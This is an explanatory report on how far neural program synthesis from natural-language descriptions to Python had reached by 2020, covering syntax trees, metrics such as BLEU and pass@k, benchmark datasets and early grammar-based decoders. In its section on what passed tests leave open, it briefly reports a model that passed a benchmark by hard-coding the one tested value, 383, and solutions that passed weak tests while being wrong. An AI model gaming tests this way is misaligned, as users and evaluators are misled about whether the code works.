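# Neural program synthesis from natural-language descriptions: how far it had reached by 2020 in generating loops, branches and function calls

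## What does it take to turn a description into a Python program?

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a handful of examples or a sentence in ordinary language, and the program can be anything from a spreadsheet formula to a function in a language such as Python. In neural program synthesis, a neural network produces the program after training on many existing programs and, usually, descriptions of them.

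Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, traces the idea of program synthesis to 1945, when Alan Turing expected machines to take over the mechanical parts of writing their own instructions. Compilers later took over some of that work, but a compiler only translates a finished program into machine instructions by fixed rules. A synthesizer has to find a way to do the task, which in practice means searching through many candidate programs. It must also output code. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, separates synthesis from program induction, in which a network learns to imitate a program and returns answers without producing a readable program. With induction, it is very hard to be sure that the answers stay correct on inputs much larger than those in training.

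For most of this history, researchers aimed at small, specialised languages. As late as August 2021, Austin, Odena and colleagues, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, described languages like Python and C++ as "mostly" out of reach. To assess how far that was true by 2020, this report counts systems that their makers had published or shown by the end of December 2020. It also counts tests from 2021 if the model tested already existed by then.

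### One small function

Take the request "return the sum of the even numbers above 1,000 in a list". A Python programmer might write:

```python
def sum_large_evens(numbers):
    kept = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 1000 and n % 2 == 0:
            kept.append(n)
    return sum(kept)
```

The function starts with an empty list, `kept`, and goes through `numbers`. When a number is larger than 1,000 and leaves no remainder when divided by 2 (`%` gives the remainder), the function adds it to `kept`. At the end it returns the total. These six lines contain a loop (`for`), which repeats the lines under it; a branch (`if`), which runs the line under it only when a condition holds; and two function calls, `kept.append(n)` and `sum(kept)`, which run code that somebody else wrote and then return to this function. Loops, branches and calls set the order in which a program's statements run,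 which programmers call control flow.

Before Python runs a program it converts the text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose nodes are the program's statements, expressions and names. Slightly simplified, the tree for this function is:

```
FunctionDef  sum_large_evens(numbers)
 ├─ Assign   kept = []
 ├─ For      n in numbers
 │   └─ If   n > 1000 and n % 2 == 0
 │       └─ Call   kept.append(n)
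 └─ Return
     └─ Call   sum(kept)
```

The call to `append` sits inside the branch, and the branch inside the loop. A small slip in this nesting breaks the program. For example, if the last line is indented four more spaces, it becomes part of the loop, and the function stops after processing a single number. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) describe this brittleness as a basic difference between code and prose, where readers can often get past a mistake. They add that functions tend to have much deeper syntax trees than sentences do.

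Many Python programs have no loops, branches or function calls. One dataset that Austin and colleagues used pairs mathematical word problems with short programs that solve them. In one problem, two people 15 km apart start walking towards each other at 4 pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour. The program adds the speeds, divides 15 by the result and adds that to 4. This is straight-line code, meaning each statement runs once, in order. It is valid Python, but the dataset's programs were originally in a tiny special-purpose language, and Austin and colleagues found translation between the two straightforward. Python output alone is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle Python. Whether the output contains the right loops, branches and calls matters much more.

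### Three ways to say what is wanted

A logical specification of the example could look like this, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the list, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not:

result = Σᵢ xᵢ · [xᵢ > 1000 and xᵢ mod 2 = 0]

The formula specifies exactly which numbers to add, but writing it is roughly as hard as writing the program. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) note in *Program Synthesis* that users often have this difficulty with complete formal specifications.

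Input-output examples require less from the user, but many programs can fit the same example. Someone might supply the list [1200, 7, 1500] with the answer 2700, which could be the sum of the numbers above 1,000, the sum of the even numbers, or the first number plus the last. Another example containing 1,301 or 8 would distinguish the first two rules, but only a list containing 1,000 would show whether the limit itself is included. Gulwani and colleagues note that in FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers text edits from examples, millions of programs can fit the single pair "John Smith" and "Smith, J." In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) regard such ambiguity as normal in specifications, especially those from end users.

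Ordinary language conveys in a few words what would take many examples to show. Desai, Karkare and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Program Synthesis using Natural Language* about filtering, which keeps the items that meet a condition, and reducing, which combines many values into one. The example function is a filter followed by a reduction. Conditions are awkward to convey by example because the user has to include both cases that meet them and cases that don't.

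*From API to NLI* (2020) describes natural language as the most flexible kind of specification and the least effort to write, but it is also ambiguous. A request for the values "above 1,000" in a list leaves unclear whether 1,000 counts, though most people would say it doesn't, and doesn't specify what should happen if the list contains text. Some of the short programming problems that Austin and colleagues collected from paid contributors were vague, such as a request to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", and they had to edit and prune the set by hand. Each problem also came with three examples, written as tests, which helped clarify the description for the model.

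Larger software is difficult to describe even apart from the wording, because users often do not know the full scope of what they want until they begin working with a programmer or a synthesis system, as Gulwani and colleagues observe.

### Small languages and Python

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small language for one kind of task. Desai and colleagues designed one for editing text. Its main commands insert, remove, replace and print, and the rest of the grammar specifies which words or lines a command applies to. "Remove the first word of lines which start with number" becomes a single `REMOVE` command, which runs over every matching line, so the user doesn't need to write a loop.

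Their synthesizer looks up each English word in a learned dictionary of the DSL's terms and builds every program that those terms permit. It ranks the candidates by how much of the sentence each one uses, how probable its interpretation of the words is, and how natural its structure looks. Across three DSLs and 1,272 descriptions, the intended program ranked first more than 80% of the time and in the top three more than 90%. For small DSLs, this result is a fairly strong exception to Solar-Lezama's remark that the search techniques used before large language models could not exploit ordinary language.

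A DSL for lists of numbers might reduce the running example to this:

```
SUM(FILTER(numbers, AND(ABOVE(1000), EVEN)))
```

`SUM` and `FILTER` contain the loop and the branch, already written by the language's designer, which leaves seven choices. With 20 options for each, there are 20⁷ combinations, about 1.3 billion, and a computer can work through them. The Python version has 37 tokens, the words, numbers and symbols that make up code. If only 100 different tokens were possible at each position, there would be 100³⁷ sequences, or 10⁷⁴. Most would be gibberish, so both counts are crude, but the Python version still has far more possibilities. Gulwani and colleagues note that the number of programs generally grows exponentially with their length. A leading search system of the time, which looked for shorter versions of existing code, could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's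 implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of files, would have required exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

100 tokens per position is far too few, mainly because programmers make up names. Nearly 70% of the characters in code belong to names, according to Allamanis and colleagues. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020) counted 11.6 million distinct words in a large collection of Java projects, and more than 40% of the vocabulary in their test projects never appeared in the training projects. They report similar results for Python. Later uses of a name must also match it exactly, so after creating `kept` in its second line, the function must use the same spelling in the fifth and sixth.

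Python's grammar adds further choices. In Python 3.9, the `ast` module distinguishes 25 kinds of statement and 27 kinds of expression, and the body of a loop can hold any sequence of statements, including other loops. One task therefore has many correct programs. The line `return sum(n for n in numbers if n > 1000 and n % 2 == 0)` could replace the whole body of the example without changing its result on any list of whole numbers, but it would score lower on metrics that compare text, such as exact match and BLEU.

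Programs are harder to synthesize in a general-purpose language such as Python than in a domain-specific language (DSL), but a general-purpose language can serve different users. *Natural Language-Guided Programming* (2021) associates DSLs with end users who have a specific problem in a specific field, and general-purpose languages with professional developers, whose tasks vary.

### What a call can refer to

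In the example, `sum` is a built-in function. Python's *Built-in Functions* page describes these functions as always available, so the program can call `sum` without importing or defining it. The other call, `append`, is a method that every Python list has.

Calling library functions takes more knowledge. The line `return math.fsum(kept)` would add decimal numbers more accurately, but the program must first import `math`, part of the standard library that comes with Python. Libraries outside it must also be installed. PyPI, the public index from which programmers download them, listed 941,507 projects in 2026, each with its own functions and rules for calling them.

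Suppose the programmer's project already has a function `is_even` in another file. The natural condition is then `if n > 1000 and is_even(n)`. To write it, the synthesizer needs access to the project, because it can't infer from general knowledge of Python that `is_even` exists or what it takes and returns.

A function can also call itself, which is called recursion. A recursive version of the example would deal with the first number, call itself on the rest of the list, and add the two results. It would need a separate rule for the empty list, or it would never stop. Austin and colleagues show a harder case from their largest model, a sorting function that splits a list in half, calls itself on each half, and merges the sorted halves with a loop and a branch.

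*CoderEval* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts functions from real projects into six levels by what they depend on: nothing outside the function (self-contained), the standard library, public libraries, the same class (a bundle of data and functions), the same file or the wider project. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) defines self-contained code as code that uses only built-ins. Code in working projects often needs more than that. *DevEval* (2024) examined 500 projects and found that functions with links to other project code had an average of 3.22 such links. The problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python tasks from 2021, have none, so a model can do well on it without calling a project's own functions.

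### How a network writes code

A neural network does not go through 10⁷⁴ sequences. It builds a program from left to right, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. A language model is a model that estimates such probabilities for sequences of words or tokens. For a description x and a program with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole program is a product:

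P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A well-trained network should give `numbers` a high probability of coming next after `for n in`, and `return` almost none. A network limited to whole words from its training data could never produce a new name. Karampatsis and colleagues solved this by splitting words into frequent fragments, so that a model can assemble `sum_large_evens` from fragments that appear in its training data.

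Most systems before 2020 used LSTMs, networks that process one token at a time and store what they retain from earlier tokens in a fixed-size set of numbers called the state. In an encoder-decoder, one LSTM (the encoder) processes the description word by word, and a second (the decoder) starts from the resulting state and produces the code, taking each token it has produced as input for the next. That state is a bottleneck because it is all the decoder receives from the description. Attention relieves the bottleneck, as Kant explains, by giving the decoder access to the encoder's state at every word, so that the word "even" can carry extra weight when the decoder generates the condition.

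A transformer has no running state and relies on attention throughout. Each token connects directly to the others in view, so the last `kept` in the example can draw on the first, 29 tokens earlier, in a single step. Austin and colleagues' models are transformers that treat the description and program as one continuous text. They learned Python's grammar from data, whereas some earlier decoders had it built in.

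Training can happen in stages. In pre-training, a network learns from a very large body of general material, typically by predicting missing or upcoming tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on data closer to the task. Austin and colleagues pre-trained on 2.97 billion documents and then fine-tuned on 374 programming problems. In few-shot prompting, the user skips fine-tuning and puts a few solved examples into the input, without changing the network.

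Always choosing the most probable next token can lead to a poor program. For example, if the network assigns `>` a probability of 0.6 and `%` a probability of 0.4 after `if n`, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after `>` and 0.9 after `%`, then choosing `>` gives a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while choosing `%` gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search avoids this problem by keeping several partial programs, extending each one, and retaining the most probable few at every step. Another method, which is the idea behind the pass@k score, is to sample many complete programs according to the probabilities and test them all. In both methods, the probabilities reflect what code usually looks like, so a very probable program can still add up the wrong numbers.

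## How was success measured, and what did the scores miss?

A programmer can write the same function in many ways, so it isn't obvious how to mark a network's program. Before 2021, most researchers compared the text of the generated program with a reference program written by a person, and few ran it. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists nine code generation papers from 2016 to 2020. Eight of them report BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation, and one reports whether the code gave the right result when executed.

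### Four ways to mark a program

Suppose the reference is the function `sum_large_evens` from the previous section, which adds up the even numbers above 1,000 in a list, and a network produces this:

```python
def sum_large_evens(numbers):
    big = []
    for x in numbers:
        if x > 1000 and x % 2 == 0:
            big.append(x)
    return sum(big)
```

Only two variable names have changed, so the program is correct. Another network keeps all the names but writes `<` where the reference has `>`, and so adds up the even numbers below 1,000:

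```python
def sum_large_evens(numbers):
    kept = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 1000 and n % 2 == 0:
            kept.append(n)
    return sum(kept)
```

Exact match, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of outputs identical to the reference. Neither program counts.

BLEU gives partial credit. It depends on how many of the candidate's single tokens, and of its runs of two, three and four tokens, also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

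BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for candidates that are too short. It equals 1 here because all three programs have 37 tokens. The program with `<` shares 36 of its 37 tokens with the reference, 34 of 36 pairs, 32 of 35 triples and 30 of 34 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 92.8. In the renamed program seven tokens differ, and since each token belongs to several runs, the shares fall to 30 of 37, 22 of 36, 15 of 35 and 8 of 34. Its score is 47.3.

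A program is syntactically valid if the language's parser accepts it. Python's parser accepts both programs. It would accept the renamed one even with `sum(kept)` left in its last line, because Python would report the missing name only on reaching that line during a run. Validity is therefore a weak test of correctness. Yin and Neubig (2017), in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, built a system whose output always follows Python's grammar, but in the failures they examined on one dataset, the code did only part of the task.

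Functional correctness means that a program gives the right results when run on tests. For the list [1200, 7, 1500], the right result is 2700. The renamed program returns 2700 and the other returns 0.

| Program | Exact match | BLEU | Valid syntax | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two variables renamed | no | 47.3 | yes | yes |
| Wrong, `<` for `>` | no | 92.8 | yes | no |

A functional correctness score depends on which inputs the tests cover. If two programs both return 0 for an empty list, both would pass a test that uses only that input, even if one is wrong on other inputs.

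### Counting several attempts

A model that samples its output can write a different program each time, and its score then depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. One could simply draw k programs for each problem and count the problems solved, but the result would vary a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and calculate for each problem

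pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures.

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs. All five are wrong in 56 of them, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning that its results average out at the true value over many repetitions. Treating the observed pass rate, 2 in 10, as the chance of success on each attempt gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672 instead. That amounts to putting each program back before drawing the next, so the same failure can come up more than once. Chen and colleagues show that this second method gives too low a figure on average, and that some of the gap remains even when n, the number of samples, is more than five times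 k. They used 200 samples per problem, for values of k up to 100.

They also print eight answers from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for code, to a request for a function that recognises prime numbers. Three are correct. Three of the failures are the same short loop, which works for larger numbers but counts 1 as a prime. From these eight samples, pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375, and pass@5 is 0.98.

The difference matters because someone has to find the correct program among the five. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes a judge who already has the tests, and a programmer who wants one suggestion usually has none. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter rule. Its system could compile and run a fixed number of candidates on public tests, but then had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests.

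### Nine datasets

The scores in later sections come mostly from the datasets below. Kulal and colleagues compiled the figures for HearthStone, Django, NAPS and SPoC, and most of those for CONCODE.

| Dataset | Year | Language | Items | Typical length | Description | Tests per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 2015 | Python | 18,805 | 1 line | comment on the line | none |
| HearthStone | 2016 | Python | 665 | 7.7 lines | text and statistics of a game card | none |
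| CoNaLa | 2018 | Python | 2,879 | usually 1 line | programmer's question, reworded | none |
| CONCODE | 2018 | Java | 2.18 million (104,000 in the common benchmark version) | 4.4 lines | documentation of a method, plus the rest of its class | none |
| NAPS | 2018 | UAST, a language of syntax trees | 17,477 | 21.7 lines | pseudocode, mostly generated by rules | 7.5 |
| SPoC | 2019 | C++ | 18,356 | 14.7 lines | pseudocode for each line | 38.6 |
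| HumanEval | 2021 | Python | 164 | 7.8 lines | function's first line and docstring | 7.7 |
| MBPP | 2021 | Python | 974 | 6.8 lines (median 5) | usually one sentence | 3 |
| APPS | 2021 | Python | 10,000 | mostly whole programs | contest problem, often hundreds of words | roughly 15 to 26 |

The Python datasets from before 2021 cover a narrow range of Python programming. The Django dataset is the source code of a web framework. According to *Relevance Transformer* (2020), one engineer described it line by line, originally for research on turning code into pseudocode. About 70% of the items are simple operations such as imports and function declarations, according to *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code* (2022). The descriptions stay close to the code. For example, "call the function cache.close" becomes `cache.close()`. The first line of a loop and the lines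 inside it are separate items.

Each HearthStone item is a Python class that implements one card of a computer game. Its syntax tree has 137 nodes on average, compared with 17 for a line of Django. Much of this code follows a template. Evtikhiev and Sokolov note that every class inherits from one of three parent classes and that almost all contain exactly two functions.

CoNaLa comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. For *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018), annotators picked out the code that did what each question asked and separately marked any context it needed, such as imports and variable definitions. In the first labelled set, the Python snippets averaged 13.2 tokens, about a third of the length of `sum_large_evens`. Nearly 37% had separate context, and annotators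 could leave out the definition of a surrounding function, so many of the snippets would not run by themselves. The researchers also trained a classifier that automatically collected about 600,000 more pairs, which were noisier.

CONCODE uses Java methods from about 33,000 GitHub projects. Each description includes the other variables and methods of the class, which the generated code can use. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) notes that the test methods come from different projects than the training methods, which makes the test a better check of how well a system handles unfamiliar code.

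NAPS and SPoC consist of solutions to programming contests, which come with tests. People wrote only 6% of the pseudocode in NAPS, and its style varies from "increase var0 by 1" to "compute factorial". For SPoC, 59 paid contributors described every line of C++ programs that solve 677 of the easiest problems on the contest site Codeforces. A typical line of pseudocode is "for all elements in A", which already specifies a loop. SPoC therefore mostly tests whether a system can write control flow correctly rather than work out what control flow a task needs.

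HumanEval's designers wrote its problems by hand because their model had been trained on much of GitHub, where more than ten public projects contained solutions to contest problems of the kind used in APPS. Their concern was reasonable, since Evtikhiev and Sokolov left Codex out of their HearthStone comparison because it reproduced the reference classes. For MBPP, Austin and colleagues collected short problems from paid contributors; in a sample of 100, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists. APPS is much more demanding, since most of its problems require a complete program that reads input and prints output. Its descriptions average 257 to 377 words, depending on difficulty, compared with 68 for HumanEval and 26 for MBPP, according to *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024).

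In the table, every Python dataset with tests appeared in 2021. Before then, anyone using these datasets had to work in C++ or UAST to run the generated programs.

### Where text scores mislead

Exact match gives a fairly good estimate of how many outputs were right, at least on the early datasets. Yin and Neubig read 150 outputs that it had marked as failures, 100 from Django and 50 from HearthStone, and found that about 2%, or roughly three programs, were equivalent to the reference. Some used a different parameter name, for example, or spelled out a default value. I would not assume the same for whole functions written from one sentence, because a Django description usually supplies the names and a single line of code leaves little room for alternatives.

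BLEU is much less informative. On HearthStone, a baseline that only retrieved existing code scored 62.5 without a single exact match, probably because the cards share so much of their code. On CoNaLa, Evtikhiev and Sokolov found a task to join the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']` for which the output was `set(['a','b','b'])`. This joins nothing and gets the list wrong, yet it scored 48, slightly more than the correct renamed program above. They also point out that two models with the same average score can differ in how often they are right. A model that scores 50 on every output may never write a working program, while one that scores 100 on half its outputs and 0 on the rest is right half the time.

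Once researchers had tests, they could compare BLEU scores with test results. Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU for all of Codex's HumanEval samples and plotted passing and failing samples separately for four random problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. For their largest model, Austin and colleagues found little correlation between the average BLEU score on each MBPP problem and the share of samples that solved it. They suggest renamed variables as one reason.

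Some evidence supports BLEU. *CodeBLEU* (2020) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between BLEU and human ratings on three tasks, including text-to-code, much higher than the 0.60 that *CodeBERTScore* (2023) gives for BLEU and human preference on CoNaLa. But human ratings don't measure whether code passes tests, since a reader may give credit for code that is nearly right. Evtikhiev and Sokolov asked developers to grade how helpful each output was, from 0 to 4, and concluded that none of six metrics could reliably identify the better of two models on CoNaLa when the scores were less than 5 points apart. On HearthStone the threshold was 2 points, and papers had claimed progress on smaller gains than that.

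CodeBLEU was an attempt to fix BLEU's weaknesses in scoring code. It combines BLEU with a version that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, a comparison of syntax trees, and a comparison of how values pass from one variable to another. This should give fairer scores to correct programs that use different variable names, but it would do little to expose an error such as `<` in place of `>`, because that change leaves the flow of values and almost all of the syntax tree unchanged.

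### What a passed test leaves open

In one MBPP problem, the task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model deleted all occurrences of the character, but passed because no string in the three tests contained it more than twice.

To find out how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 on the original tests, but only 29 when the harder tests were added, so they estimate that about 12% of the accepted solutions would fail harder tests. The estimate rests on four problems, and a standard 95% interval around 4 in 33 runs from about 5% to 27%. Even so, test results are far less misleading than BLEU scores can be. Outright cheating was rare. In one case, the task was to recognise numbers from a particular sequence, and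 the model's program returned `True` for 383, the only member of the sequence in the tests, and `False` for everything else.

More tests reduce the problem. The extended version of HumanEval now has an average of 764 tests per task, up from fewer than 10, and the extended version of MBPP has 105, up from about 3.

### How many of the programs loop or branch?

No one seems to have published a count of how many items in any of these Python datasets contain a loop or a branch. This is a serious gap, since generated Python can be mostly straight-line code.

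The closest substitute is cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is roughly the number of points where execution can take different paths, plus one. *CoderEval* gives averages of 3.62 for HumanEval and 1.43 for CONCODE. CONCODE methods therefore average 0.43 such points. A method with a loop or branch has at least one, so at most 43% of the methods can have any, and the rest must be straight-line code. HumanEval's average of 2.62 points suggests that loops and branches are common there, though it doesn't set a similar limit.

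*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) counted slightly fewer than 100 MBPP test functions with nested loops, which would be just under a fifth of the 500 test problems. Austin and colleagues say, without giving numbers, that MBPP uses loops and conditions more than their dataset of mathematical word problems does. Recursion is extremely rare in both MBPP and HumanEval, according to *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025).

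In *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five postgraduate students labelled each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and 164 from MBPP, with the concept that mattered most for solving it. The five most common concepts, which included control flow, covered 72% of the HumanEval problems and 77% of the MBPP problems. A problem labelled "mathematics" can easily need a loop too, so the labels don't show how many problems need control flow. The students also rated 85% of the HumanEval problems and 90% of the MBPP problems as easy, so even a high score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle difficult control flow.

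### Why two research communities disagreed

Language researchers reported steady gains in generating Python during these years. Yin and Neubig improved on the best earlier system's exact-match accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on HearthStone and 9.3 on Django, and presented their method as a way to scale up to complex programs. Yet in 2021 Austin and colleagues still described program synthesis in general-purpose languages as mostly out of reach.

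The language researchers came to code from translation and from semantic parsing, which turns sentences into database queries and other formal expressions. They worked with pairs of texts, and an overlap score is easy to calculate even when the code can't run because an import is missing. Evtikhiev and Sokolov criticize BLEU but see reasons to keep metrics of this kind. Writing tests for every new language and task takes a lot of work, small models may pass too few tests for a useful comparison, and developers can often fix code that is nearly right. The language researchers also knew their scores had limits. Yin and Neubig wrote in a footnote that neither exact match nor BLEU was ideal, and they checked the 150 failures partly for that reason.

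Synthesis researchers start from a specification that the program must satisfy, so they count the version with `<` as wrong, however much text it shares with the reference. The specification is usually a set of input-output examples. As Kulal and colleagues explain, such examples check the result precisely but reveal little about the steps in between, and most programs synthesized from them were short. The longer ones came from areas such as text editing, where the steps are easier to recover. A search in a general-purpose language also has far more programs to consider.

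Both sides were partly right, because they were measuring different things. The gains on Django were probably real, since exact match missed few correct lines, but they were in translating one described line at a time. They don't show that a system could write a working function with a loop and a branch. The synthesis researchers' pessimism reflected the languages their systems had targeted more than any large test of Python programs. NAPS and SPoC partly joined the two traditions by combining descriptions in words with tests for every program, but neither used Python, and SPoC's pseudocode already gave the steps in order.

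## How did neural networks write Python before 2020?

*Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016) described the leading system of its time for turning descriptions into Python. The system was trained on HearthStone cards, whose names and attributes, such as cost, attack and health, usually reappear in the classes that implement them. It wrote code one character at a time, but names like "Tirion Fordring" are too rare for a network to learn to spell, so at each step it could instead copy a whole attribute or one word from the card's name or text.

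The training data didn't show which parts of the code to copy. In `init('Tirion Fordring', 8, 6, 6)`, the 8 could be a newly written character or a copy of the card's cost. Each 6 could be new, a copy of the attack value or a copy of the health value. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to produce the three numbers alone. Ling and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ways:

P(y | x) = Σ_ω Π_t P(r_t | earlier code, x) · P(s_t | earlier code, x, r_t)

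Here ω is one way of producing the code y from the card x, r_t is the method chosen at a step (write or copy, and from where), and s_t is the text that method adds. Training raises the sum over all these ways, so the network learns when copying works without labels that show when to copy. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the code, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them.

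The system reached 62.3% exact match on Django, the dataset of single described lines, and 4.5% on HearthStone, or three of the 66 test cards. Without the copying, the scores fell to 40.8% and zero. Some later papers give Ling and colleagues' HearthStone result as 6.1% with a BLEU score of 67.1, but those figures come from two variants of the system. Exact match was only slightly higher, at 4.8%, on a larger dataset that Ling and colleagues compiled from 13,297 Magic: The Gathering cards implemented in Java. Its training set was 22 times as large as HearthStone's, though the classes were three times as long.

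The few correct cards closely resembled cards in the training data. The network got "Madder Bomber" right because it had trained on "Mad Bomber", which has the same effect but deals 3 damage instead of 6. For "Preparation", it got the name and attributes right but wrote an unrelated effect, which sets the attack of a minion (a creature that players put on the board) to 3. Only the number 3 in that effect came from the card. Ling and colleagues considered checking cards by running them, but left this for later work because many effects are conditional or random, so a single run can't confirm them.

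### Building a tree instead of a text

Ling and colleagues' network had to learn Python's grammar from examples, and the HearthStone dataset has only 533 training cards. Yin and Neubig supplied the grammar in advance. Their network builds a syntax tree, and an ordinary program then converts the tree into Python text.

The network has two kinds of action. One applies a grammar rule, which expands a node of the tree into its parts. For example, the rule for a function call is

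Call → expr[func] expr*[args] keyword*[keywords]

A call consists of an expression for the function, a list of arguments (the asterisk marks a list), and a list of arguments passed by name. The other kind of action emits a token to fill a leaf of the tree with a name or a value. Some values, such as strings, need several tokens, so an end token closes the leaf.

Yin and Neubig's example is the request to sort `my_list` in descending order, for which the Python is `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)`. The network always expands the leftmost unfinished node and completes everything below it before moving right:

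```
 1  root      → Expr
 2  Expr      → expr[value]
 3  expr      → Call
 4  Call      → expr[func]  expr*[args]  keyword*[keywords]
 5  expr      → Name
 6  Name      → str
 7  emit        sorted
 8  emit        (end)
 9  expr*     → expr
10  expr      → Name
11  Name      → str
12  emit        my_list
13  emit        (end)
14  keyword*  → keyword
15  keyword   → str[arg]  expr[value]
16  emit        reverse
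17  emit        (end)
18  expr      → Name
19  Name      → str
20  emit        True
21  emit        (end)
```

Yin and Neubig list the first 14 actions, and the other seven follow from the same grammar. At step 5 the open node is an expression, so the network can choose only among rules that expand expressions. The grammar has 222 rules for Django and 100 for HearthStone. No sequence of actions can leave a bracket open or put a keyword in the wrong place.

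Loops and branches have rules of the same form:

For → expr[target] expr[iter] stmt*[body] stmt*[orelse]

If → expr[test] stmt*[body] stmt*[orelse]

The loop's body is a list of statements (`stmt*`), and an `if` is a statement, so it can go there. Take part of the function from the first section, with a simpler condition:

```python
for n in numbers:
    if n > 1000:
        kept.append(n)
```

In outline, the network would build it like this:

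```
stmt → For
For  → expr[target]  expr[iter]  stmt*[body]  stmt*[orelse]
   target   n
   iter     numbers
   body     stmt* → stmt,  stmt → If
            If → expr[test]  stmt*[body]  stmt*[orelse]
               test     n > 1000
               body     kept.append(n)
               orelse   (empty)
   orelse   (empty)
```

Another loop could go inside the `if`, and so on without limit. The conversion program works out the indentation from the tree, so the network never has to predict it. But the network can still attach a statement to the wrong node, such as by putting the function's final `return` in the loop's body.

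The grammar determines which programs are possible, and the network determines which of them is likely. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its actions a₁ to a_T, given the description x:

P(tree | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · p(a_T | x, a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

This has the same form as the product for tokens in the first section, and T is 21 in the sorting example. The system uses beam search with 15 partial trees.

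An LSTM decoder supplies the probabilities. At each step it updates its state s_t from the previous state and four other inputs:

s_t = LSTM([a_t₋₁, c_t, p_t, n_t], s_t₋₁)

The decoder's inputs are the previous action (a_t₋₁), the words of the description weighted by attention (c_t), the type of the node to expand (n_t), and information from the parent (p_t), which is the action that created that node. At step 9, for example, the decoder starts on the arguments of the call. The previous action closed the name `sorted`, but the rule that opened the argument list came at step 4. What Yin and Neubig call parent feeding passes the decoder's state at step 4 directly to step 9. In the loop example, it connects the start of the body to the `For` rule, skipping the steps that specify `n` and `numbers`.

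Names can come from a fixed vocabulary or from the description:

P(emit v) = P(generate) · P(v | generate) + P(copy) · P(v | copy)

At step 12, `my_list` is not in the vocabulary, so the first product is zero. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to copying and, among the words it could copy, assigns 0.9 to `my_list`, the name's total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

### What the parts contributed

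Yin and Neubig compared their system with several others on the same data and then removed its parts one at a time. The figures are exact match, averaged over three runs for their own system:

| System | HearthStone | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the most similar training example | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Encoder-decoder from machine translation | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| Seq2Tree, with replacement of rare words | 13.6% | 39.4% |
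| Ling and colleagues | 4.5% | 62.3% |
| Yin and Neubig | 16.2% | 71.6% |
| the same, without parent feeding | 10.6% | 71.5% |
| the same, without copying | 3.0% | 32.3% |

Copying mattered most on both datasets. Without it, the system did worse on Django than the translation model, which had its own way of replacing unknown words. Parent feeding made almost no difference on Django, where the trees are small, but added 5.6 points on HearthStone. Yin and Neubig conclude that it matters more when trees are larger. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because 5.6 points amounts to fewer than four cards.

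A chain of rules that each have a single part, like steps 9 to 11 above, can be merged into one rule. Merging the common chains had about as much effect on HearthStone as the change above. It cut the average card from 173 actions to 142 and raised exact match from 10.1% to the 16.2% in the table. On Django, it lowered the score slightly.

Seq2Tree also builds trees, but it learns their structure from data. Yin and Neubig found that 21.2% of its HearthStone trees and 10.9% of its Django trees broke the grammar. With a way to handle rare words, it still came within two cards of their system's score on HearthStone.

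### Did these programs loop and branch?

A score of 71.6% on Django is little evidence of how well a model could write whole loops, because the dataset separates a loop's first line from the lines inside it. One of Yin and Neubig's examples describes going through the numbers from 0 up to the length of `result`, and the reference code is just `for i in range(len(result)):`. The dataset splits branches the same way. In one copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, `if six.PY2:` is a complete item, and in another copy there, the description "if not," is paired with a bare `else:`.

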